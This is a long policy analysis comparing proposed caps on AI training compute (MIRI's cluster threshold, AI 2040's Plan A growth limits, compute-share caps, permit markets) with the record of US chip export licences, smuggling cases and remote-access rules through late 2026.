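A ban on large training runs works only if inspectors can find the chips that could carry one out, and they cannot visit every office with a few graphics cards. MIRI's draft therefore leaves a group of connected chips unmonitored if its combined power is no more than 16 H100-equivalents. Running day and night at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach the training cap:

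10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds ≈ 5 years

This estimate uses the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. The chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so a developer who managed to do the whole run with them would need two and a half years.

The unit matters as much as the number. The allowance is measured in H100-equivalents, so if chips become eight times as fast as an H100, two of them will use it up and the five years will not get shorter. A limit of 16 chips of any kind would have let unmonitored computing power grow with every new generation. The drawback of measuring in H100-equivalents is that the rule would gradually reach smaller groups of machines, and eventually a single chip. Aguirre expects the same under his own limits.

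MIRI's rule is easier to evade with several clusters. A hundred clusters, each just within the limit, have enough computing power for a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 18 days. Constantly exchanging data over ordinary internet connections would make them much slower, but developers are getting better at this kind of training. The agreement therefore has to define when separate clusters count as one, and inspectors need a way to detect when someone has bought 1,600 chips in small lots.

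### A limit on growth

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, takes a different approach in *AI 2040*. In its Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group stresses that Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under the deal, the participating countries' production of AI chips and robots can grow at most fourfold a year. By 2032 the American limits are 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year, but fourfold growth is two doublings. They may mean the whole economy, which grows by about 85% a year in the scenario.

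Limiting growth to fourfold a year would hardly slow the build-up of AI compute today. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that the world's AI compute would grow 4.1-fold a year without a cap. At fourfold a year, the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted would become 5 billion in a little over four years. The limit starts to matter later in the scenario, when AI systems and robots can build factories, chips and more robots far faster than people could.

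A growth cap also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose a country may quadruple its chip production each year, from 1 million to 4 million in the first year, but it makes 5 million. If officials base the next limit on actual production, the country may make 20 million chips the following year, which rewards it for exceeding the cap. If they base it on the previous limit, the country may make 16 million.

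Chips in games consoles and home computers are another difficulty, because in large enough numbers they could train AI too. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends Plan A, reports that the plan would leave these chips alone at first. If production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments might have to cap them as well, have manufacturers redesign them to be useless for training, or cap only those that had not been redesigned.

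A limit on chips doesn't restrict how their owners use them, so Plan A also has inspectors monitor the data centres and makes all AI research public.

### A limit on one use of compute

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit what a company does with its chips, however many it has. Both also worked on Plan A. They want AI companies to publish regular reports of what their compute was used for, which an outside auditor would check. They call such a report a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Companies would then move compute away from capabilities R&D, the research, experiments and training that make AI more capable. The proposal illustrates this with an imaginary company, whose percentages are rounded:

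| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some of the customer traffic also makes models more capable, because the company trains on it. With that traffic included, the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%.

Suppose the company has a million H100-equivalents. It used 660,000 of them to improve its models and may now use 200,000. If its total compute triples every year, it will have 3 million a year later, and 20% of that is 600,000. After about 13 months it will be back at 660,000 without ever having broken the cap. The general rule is:

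years to recover = log(size of the cut) ÷ log(yearly growth in total compute)

| Cap on capabilities share | Cut from 66% | Recovery if compute triples yearly | Recovery if it quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 times | 13 months | 10 months |
| 15% | 4.4 times | 16 months | 13 months |
| 5% | 13.2 times | 28 months | 22 months |

A share cap therefore sets a company back by a fixed number of months, after which its research compute grows as fast as before. To hold the company at 200,000 H100-equivalents, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 20% to 6.7% after one year and to 2.2% after two. The setback could also be shorter than the table shows, because the cap leaves the company with much more compute for serving customers. If it can find enough customers, it will earn more money to buy chips.

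Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By an intelligence explosion they mean a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Their estimate is close to the 13 to 16 months in the table, but the two figures measure different things. Researchers who lose three-quarters of their compute keep their existing models and methods, and can drop their least promising experiments, so progress might slow by less than the compute figures suggest. It could also slow by more, because some advances require starting again from scratch, which is much harder with less compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models a tenfold cut by treating all AI progress as one long training run, which leaves out these restarts, so it probably understates the delay.

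The estimate also assumes that the cap works from the first day. Larsen and Dean published their proposal quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any one detail. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's proposed halt.

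The cap's effect depends on which work counts as capabilities R&D. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that they have no crisp definition and many edge cases. For example, a team that studies how to make a model follow instructions reliably is doing safety research but also improving the product.

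### Floors, fixed amounts and when to start

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) avoids part of this problem by setting minimums for other uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so it could not use that 25% to get ahead of its competitors in secret, and auditors would not have to judge whether the research was really about safety. But a published discovery that makes AI more capable helps every company, as well as rivals abroad.

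A cap could instead limit the amount of research compute, rather than its share. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute as the first of several restrictions. A cap of 200,000 H100-equivalents would stay the same however many chips a company bought, whereas a share cap allows more research compute as the company buys more chips. A 15% share cap lets a company with 3 million H100-equivalents use 450,000 for capabilities R&D but allows a rival with 200,000 only 30,000. A fixed cap of 200,000 would not restrict the smaller company, though its owner might be tempted to set up a second company to get another allowance.

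Researchers also disagree about when to start slowing down. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends first defining the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous, and requiring companies to move resources away from the riskiest research only after they pass it. The group isn't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so waiting makes sense from its point of view. Lifland and colleagues think the American government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, although preparing would make the order cheaper and more effective.

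### Who gets the permits

A cap on each training run applies equally to everyone, but a cap on total compute has to be divided among companies. Suppose three companies used 60, 30 and 10 units of compute last year. The government now allows 60 units in all, and a permit for one unit is worth US$1 billion.

| Method | Company A | Company B | Company C | Government receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 36 units | 18 units | 6 units | Nothing |
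| Equal shares | 20 units | 20 units | 20 units | Nothing |
| Auction | What it buys | What it buys | What it buys | US$60 billion |

If the companies can trade freely, the compute should end up with the same users in all three cases, as happens with fishing quota. The initial division mainly determines who gets the US$60 billion. This stops being true if Company A tries to put a rival out of business by refusing to sell it permits or by buying permits that Company A doesn't need. Iceland limits the share of its fishing quota that one company can hold, and a compute market with so few large buyers would probably need a similar rule.

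Bornstein and Bedi reject dividing the cap equally among companies. They argue that it would be unfair to give OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a small company that makes software for lawyers. Equal shares would also reward a company for splitting itself into several. They prefer free allowances to an auction because companies that had to buy permits might move to countries without a cap.

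They borrow their method, called benchmarking, from existing pollution markets:

allowance = company's output × benchmark × adjustment

A company's output is the number of FLOP it performs for its customers, and the benchmark is the power that a reasonably efficient company would need to perform them. Suppose two companies do the same amount of computing, and the benchmark gives each an allowance of 100 units of power. One needs only 80 and can sell the other 20 or save them for later. The second needs 125 and has to buy 25 more or do less computing. The regulator can also adjust allowances, for example to favour companies with clean energy or to penalise one that broke the rules.

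Bornstein and Bedi also show mathematically that such a market reduces computing. They assume that extra compute improves a model by less and less, at a rate set by a number k. If each FLOP costs a to perform and a permit for it costs b, the most profitable amount of compute is:

(k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Without permits, b is zero. If k is 1 and the permit costs as much as the computing, the company does 29% less computing than it would without permits. The formula does not include the size of the company's free allowance, because a company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling that permit. A free permit therefore discourages computing as much as a purchased one.

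The calculation covers only one year, however. Over several years, a company that does more computing receives more free permits because its recorded output is higher, which gives it a reason to do more. New Zealand's fishermen likewise caught more fish when they knew that their quotas would depend on past catches. And since every company's allowance rises with its own output, the total can keep growing, so the method makes computing more efficient without firmly capping it.

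Bornstein and Bedi can accept this because they want to save energy and help smaller companies, not prevent superintelligence. Their limit covers inference but not training. Larsen and Dean would do almost the opposite, pushing companies to use more compute to serve customers so that less remains for building better models. A company subject to both rules would have to serve more customers under Larsen and Dean's rule and buy permits to do so under Bornstein and Bedi's.

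### Auctions and risk

According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the governments in Plan A auction their permits and use the money to pay citizens a dividend. In 2032 a permit for one robot costs about US$200,000. If 60 million of the 80 million robots allowed in the United States were new that year, their permits would bring in US$12 trillion, or about US$35,000 for every American. The scenario's dividend is US$45,000, so the rest would have to come from compute permits or elsewhere.

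These sums are so large because the scenario assumes extraordinary economic growth, but the idea behind them doesn't depend on the exact figures. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that if AI could do all human work, the scarcest resource would be the machines it runs on, and nearly all income would go to the owners of computers and robots. A government that gave permits away in that situation would hand most of the economy's income to the existing owners. Growiec and colleagues include permits among the ways to share this income, but they think the options most likely to work are taxing capital to pay for a universal income or giving everyone a stake in the capital itself.

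To keep the riskiest project from simply outbidding the others, Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, suggests making risky projects buy more permits. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs, and independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier:

permits required = training compute × risk multiplier

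Suppose a permit for 10²⁶ FLOP costs US$1 billion and two companies each want to use that much. A careful company with a multiplier of 0.8 would pay US$800 million, and a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would pay US$1.5 billion. The careless company would have a good reason to improve its safeguards, since matching the careful one would save it US$700 million, but it would have the same reason to put pressure on the evaluators. The multiplier brings back the judgements about danger that a compute limit was meant to avoid, and makes large sums of money depend on them.

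The multiplier also loosens the cap. If every company earned a multiplier of 0.8, the same number of permits would allow 25% more training. The regulator would have to issue fewer permits to keep total training the same.

### What happened when Europe issued too many permits

The European Union started its carbon market in 2005. Power stations and factories had to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and governments gave most of the permits away. Governments had only estimates of past emissions to go by, and companies had an incentive to estimate high. The first audited figures, released in April 2006, showed that companies had emitted less than their permits allowed. The price of a permit, which had been about €30, fell by half within days and was close to zero by the end of 2007.

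A small surplus is enough to cause such a crash. If companies need 95 permits and the government has issued 100, any company that is short can buy a spare one. Sellers can't charge much, because five permits will go unused anyway. In Bornstein and Bedi's formula, b falls to zero and the company computes as much as it did before.

The EU partly fixed the problem by setting lower caps and, from 2013, making most power companies buy their permits at auction. But the 2008 financial crisis had cut industrial output and left another large surplus of permits, so since 2019 a reserve has automatically taken permits off the market when too many are unused. Christoph reports that emissions covered by the system have fallen by about 47%. The carbon price caused only part of this drop, because subsidies for wind and solar power and the decline of coal also contributed.

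Christoph concludes that a flawed carbon price was better than none. That may be right for carbon, because tighter limits later could make up for a few years of weak ones. It is less reassuring for compute caps if someone expects superintelligence within a few years, because the EU took over a decade to fix its surplus of allowances.

A compute cap set too high would in one respect be easier to correct than Europe's emissions cap. European emissions were falling, so surplus permits lasted for years, whereas demand for training compute is growing so fast that it would use up a 30% surplus in about ten weeks. This helps only if the cap is a fixed total. A share cap or growth cap set too high stays too high until someone changes it.

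Europe's first mistake was to hand out permits before it had audited figures. The compute reports that Larsen and Dean propose could help a government avoid this. If companies had already published several rounds of audited reports, the government could use them to set a cap instead of asking companies what they needed. Larsen and Dean also expect such reports to make later rules quicker to write.

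Letting companies save unused permits would be a bigger problem for AI training than for carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage this year as next, so regulators can let companies keep unused carbon permits. But a company that saved a training allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP a year for ten years could then do a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which might produce a model far more dangerous than ten smaller ones. A market in training permits would therefore need an expiry date on each permit or a separate limit on each run.

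### Would a cap protect the biggest companies?

Grandfathering gives the most permits to the companies that already use the most compute, and newcomers have to buy permits from them. A share cap also keeps companies in the same order by size. Fist and colleagues warn against creating any regulatory system that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

Bornstein and Bedi reply that their market would help small companies, because an efficient start-up could sell the permits it doesn't need. This is true under their rules, but the start-up would earn that money by selling a larger competitor its right to serve customers. Plan A does more for newcomers. In its scenario, all AI research is public, so large companies lose the secret methods that keep them ahead, and dozens of companies catch up with them. The large companies would oppose this plan. A fixed cap on research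 compute would also help small companies, since only the largest would reach it.

### The United States and China

The United States and China would find it hard to agree on how to divide a world total between them. China has about four times as many people, so equal shares per person would give it about four times as many chips. Shares based on the chips each country already has would give the United States far more. The same rule applied to robots would give China more, because it already has many more of them. The two countries might be able to trade a concession on chips for one on robots, but there is no rule for dividing the total that both already accept.

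Plan A's growth limit gives every country the same rate, which in practice works like grandfathering because countries keep their relative positions. A country with 10 million chips and one with 2 million would have 640 million and 128 million after three years of fourfold growth. The ratio would be the same, but the gap would have grown from 8 million to 512 million. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run is easier to agree on in this respect, since it is the same for every country and doesn't have to be divided among them.

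*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a broader criticism of the scenario, in which countries ban a training practice everywhere if those with most of the bargaining power consider it unsafe. It argues that this leaves the United States and China threatening each other as before, only with better information, and that a real deal would specify in advance what is forbidden. It anticipates the reply that the plan was meant only to provide a channel for well-informed bargaining. Under the plan, each side could also destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down, which adds stability because neither would gain much by leaving.

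Lifland and colleagues would start the cap without China. They argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American research. If American models were weaker, Chinese companies would have less to copy. That works as long as Chinese companies are behind. If they caught up, an American cap would hold back only American companies, and Congress would be under great pressure to lift it.

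### Better algorithms

Better algorithms weaken a cap just as they weaken a threshold. If they continue to have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, they multiply effective compute by 2.5 a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in training compute, that is a tenfold increase. A fixed cap on training runs would stop the fourfold growth but not the gains from algorithms. To hold models at the same level of capability, a regulator would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to 4 × 10²³ after one year and 1.6 × 10²³ after two.

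By the same estimate, algorithms would be about 40 times as efficient after four years, which weakens MIRI's rule for small clusters. A cluster of 16 H100s can perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which would then achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Its owner could wait four years, train for one, and match a model trained today with eight times the compute the cap allows. This may well overstate the danger, because developers with little compute seem to have gained much less than average from new algorithms.

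The proposals deal with algorithmic progress in different ways. MIRI would ban the research, which means policing what scientists work on as well as what their computers do. The countries in Plan A try to get most AI improvement from larger training runs, because they can count chips and switch them off but cannot take back an idea once people know it. Critics doubt that this would stop somebody from discovering a much more efficient learning algorithm. Larsen and Dean's cap covers the experiments used to test new algorithms, so it should slow algorithmic progress too. The effect would be smaller if the next breakthrough came from an idea that takes few chips to test.

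Aguirre accepts that better algorithms would force his limit down, and that limiting compute might eventually stop being useful. He defends the cap as a way to gain time. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure what models can do and adjust the compute limits accordingly. If models improved too quickly, companies would have to devote even more of their compute to customers and published safety research. Outside testers would need access to unreleased models, since a company could otherwise use its best model for research and show the testers a weaker one.

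## Chip export licences: quantity limits on compute in practice

None of these caps is in force. The closest any government has come is the American export licence system, which has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2025 the United States almost set a numerical limit on the chips most other countries could buy. American law applies to chips designed or made with American technology, even if a factory in Taiwan makes them for a data centre in Malaysia.

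### How a licence works

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, first has to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. It uses a score called total processing performance (TPP), which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. In simplified form:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

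An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, with 8-bit numbers. Its score is the same with 16-bit numbers, because the chip runs at half the speed.

The strictest controls begin at a score of 4,800. A weaker chip can still be controlled if it has high performance for its area, because a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The first version of the test, in 2022, also included how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. Officials tightened the test a year later to stop such products, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

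To export controlled chips, the seller applies for a licence and names the buyer, the number of chips and their intended use. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments can object. The Bureau then refuses the licence, approves it or approves it with conditions.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China, for example, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to JD Supra (2026). That includes Nvidia's H200 and, narrowly, AMD's MI325X, which scores 20,919. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists certifications that American customers have enough supply, that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips, and that there are safeguards against unauthorised remote use. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers.

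After delivery, an American official can visit the buyer to see whether the chips are still there, but this "end-use check" requires the host government's consent. A domestic regulator, such as a New Zealand fisheries officer inspecting a New Zealand boat, doesn't need a foreign government's permission. China had often delayed end-use checks. In October 2022 the Bureau announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the company concerned would go on a list that makes American goods harder to buy, with a near-total ban possible after another 60 days. Within about two months the Bureau had taken some two dozen Chinese companies off the list because its officials had finally managed to check them.

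### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mainly on the country.

Buyers from 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, faced few limits. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect refusals. Every other country, from Switzerland to India, received a national allocation of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. Dividing this by the score of one H100 gives the number of chips:

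790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

This is the cap of 50,000 chips per country that Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* reports. A government that signed an agreement with the United States could double it. The B200, a newer Nvidia chip, scores 36,000, so the same limits allowed fewer of them:

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
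| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| National allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| National allocation with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 |

If 49,900 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for about 60 training runs at the EU's threshold. The allocation would have kept most countries far behind the United States without shutting them out of AI.

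The rule had two weaknesses as a quota. Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national total, so 30 buyers at the small-order limit could have imported as many chips in one year as the allocation allowed in three. The rule also did not divide a country's allocation among its companies, so whoever got licences first would have used it up, as happens when fishing boats share a single catch limit.

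Large data-centre operators could avoid the national allocations by applying for approved status, for which the Bureau would check their security and customers. An approved company from the United States or a close ally could build almost anywhere, as long as it kept at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An operator from one of the other countries could obtain approval for a single country and import up to about 320,000 chips there over two years, more than six times the ordinary national allocation. The security review would therefore have mattered more than the cap for the biggest projects.

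The Bureau never had to administer this system. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told staff not to enforce it.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

The rule stayed in American law, unenforced, until 19 November 2026 because an announcement cannot repeal a published regulation. Parts of it restated older guidance, and exporters could not be sure which of those parts still applied, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Meanwhile, companies in Singapore and several neighbouring countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, and data centres there multiplied.

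In March 2026 Reuters obtained a draft of a new worldwide system, which The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reproduces. It set conditions by the size of the installation:

| Chips | Condition |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Possibly a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
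| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export-control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The draft contained no national total. It would have let officials negotiate each large sale, as they had already done with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which agreed to invest in the United States. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft could make smuggling harder and large data centres more secure. But he worried that the administration wanted bargaining power over allies more than security, because the draft applied to every country.

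Objections from American AI companies led the administration to drop the plan just over a week after the Commerce Department confirmed it, according to the Tom's Hardware article *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

### Selling to China in batches of 75,000

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China and take a 25% fee. The January 2026 rule put this into practice. It limits sales to China to half the number sold in America, so the limit rises whenever American customers buy more.

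The licences themselves contained firmer numbers, which the chairman of a congressional committee published in November 2026 under a rarely used power. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December and May, and the Bureau had approved 879,868, or about a quarter (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). If all the approved chips had been H200s, they would have equalled about 6% of the world stock of AI chips that Epoch AI counted.

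Several of the approvals listed in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) are for 75,000 chips. Nvidia could ship that many to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could ship that many to each of two subsidiaries, one owned by ByteDance and one by Tencent. The Bureau appears to have set a ceiling for each customer and each manufacturer, so that a company could double its allowance by buying from both. This is closer to a company quota than anything else in force, although nobody may trade it and there is no published total.

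Hardly any of these chips arrived. By May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200 but had received none, and in July, seven months after the president's announcement, a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had started but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Before the first deliveries, Reuters reported that the American security conditions might deter China from buying any. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

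Counting approvals would therefore have greatly overstated how much compute China gained. A regulator would need delivery records to count chips against a quota, just as a fisheries office deducts the fish a boat lands.

Critics thought the Bureau had approved too many chips for the wrong buyers. Nearly a third of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of companies that allegedly work with China's military. But some buyers were added to the list only after their licences were approved, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee also said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on intermediaries that might be fronts for smugglers.

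The fee gives the government a financial interest in approving licences. If each chip sold for US$25,000, the approved sales would bring in about US$5.5 billion, more than twenty times the Bureau's annual budget.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent time on them in Southeast Asia. The Bureau had long advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller didn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. The limits on chips inside China therefore didn't cover the compute that Chinese companies rented elsewhere, which kept growing. The Institute for Progress estimates that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

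The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which replaced the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to limit this rented compute. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or 21 other embargoed countries. That limit is equivalent to 758 H100s or 334 B200s, according to National Law Review. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so a cluster just below the limit is of little use for training a leading model.

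Because a company might rent several such clusters in different places, the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. It exempts compute used only for recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop.

The limit also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting large amounts of compute to a Chinese company, the data centre itself needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

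Exporters must do much of the checking. They have to obtain the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knew about any forbidden use. This gives exporters a strong reason to ask questions, but the answers come from the data centre, which earns money from the customers it is reporting on. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there are not exported, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent those chips.

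The Bureau thought the risk of smuggling in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil was high enough to require a licence for every shipment of these chips there, unless the recipient is an American company. The seller must then send monthly reports. A similar requirement applies to shipments to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

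The rule may not survive a lawsuit. The Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether the Bureau has the authority for everything in the new rule. The Bureau also maintains that since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. It has invited companies that broke this supposed requirement to report themselves, although many had relied on its earlier advice.

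According to the Bureau's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of the Bureau's own experts. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before.

Chinese AI companies hurried to reserve capacity abroad after hearing that a rule was coming, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Within days of the rule taking effect, Nvidia reportedly told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop deliveries to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Morales, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, 2026). The halt may last only until data centres find out how to get a licence.

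### Smugglers and the officials looking for them

The Bureau had a budget of about US$191 million in 2025, which Congress raised to about US$235 million for 2026. It has fewer than 600 staff, who oversee exports of everything from machine tools to chemicals. They carry out more than a thousand end-use checks a year across all these goods. In early 2025 a single export-control officer covered the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

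One customer in that region, Singapore-based Megaspeed, bought more than US$4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, about 25 times the Bureau's budget for 2025. American authorities investigated for over two years whether Megaspeed had passed chips to China, which the company denies having done. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the trade blacklist until late November 2026, after press reports had linked Nvidia's chief executive to a former Megaspeed executive and made the case a scandal.

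Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Researchers have to infer these figures from advertisements, press reports and court cases. A national quota would be of little use if estimates of the illegal supply varied more than tenfold.

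Smugglers generally hide the real buyer behind other companies and give false information about where the chips are going. American prosecutors have brought several cases:

- In November 2025 they charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia.
- In December 2025 they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least US$160 million worth of H100s and H200s.
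- In March 2026 they charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro.

American law allows a civil penalty of twice the value of an illegal shipment. If a smuggler makes US$3 million on servers worth US$10 million, the expected penalty exceeds his profit when his chance of being caught and fined the full US$20 million is above 15%. But a shell company can close without paying, so the threat of prison, up to 20 years for each deliberate violation, probably deters more people than the fine.

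Once chips have left America, American prosecutors depend on counterparts abroad, whose own laws may not forbid a sale that breaks American rules. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers worth about US$390 million. In July 2026 authorities in Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying documents, and in August prosecutors there indicted nine people over Supermicro servers smuggled to China. Such cases are easier to bring when someone has falsified a document, because a buyer who told the truth and then shipped the chips onwards might have committed no crime under local law.

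Some governments have begun to collect records themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American officials have also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments. Location checks built into the chips would go further.

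### Changing the rules every six months

Between October 2022 and November 2026, the Bureau published a significant rule on advanced chips about every six months, and the administration changed course between rules as well:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on AI chips for China |
| October 2023 | Stricter performance test, more countries covered |
| April 2024 | Corrections and clarifications |
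| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule and, a day later, new duties for chip factories |
| May 2025 | Administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for H200-class chips to China |
| March 2026 | Draft worldwide system leaks, then disappears |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, AI Diffusion Rule formally rescinded |

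Iceland's parliament amended its fisheries law about as often in the 1990s, so frequent change doesn't by itself make a system fail. But Icelandic boat owners could see that the system would stay, while the chip rules reversed direction. Prosecutors in the Texas case announced the guilty pleas on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said China could buy the H200. A company deciding whether to build a data centre in Malaysia needs to know the rules for several years ahead, but it would have found three different sets of rules in January 2025, May 2025 and November 2026.

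Licensing can also be slow. In 2023 the Bureau took an average of 38 days to decide an application, across all products. By August 2025 it had its worst backlog in more than three decades, according to Reuters. Each new licensing requirement adds to the queue, and the November 2026 rule created several.

Some of the changes responded to real evasion. For example, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's chips could design its own and have them made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore required chip factories to treat most advanced chips as controlled unless the factory could show otherwise or the designer had official approval. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to show otherwise. Holland & Knight warn that, as a side effect, designers from Israel,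 an American ally, face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

### The case against the licences, and for them

Allied governments disliked the AI Diffusion Rule because it ranked them. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, so a company could have bought chips freely for a data centre in Germany but not for one in neighbouring Poland. The European Commission complained that this would split the EU's single market. Singapore has reacted more cautiously to the new licences. The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026) quotes the country's deputy prime minister as saying that officials are asking local businesses how the rule affects them. Analysts at the rating agency Fitch expect data-centre investment across Asia to slow and Southeast Asian governments to find it harder to court Chinese investors while keeping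 access to American chips.

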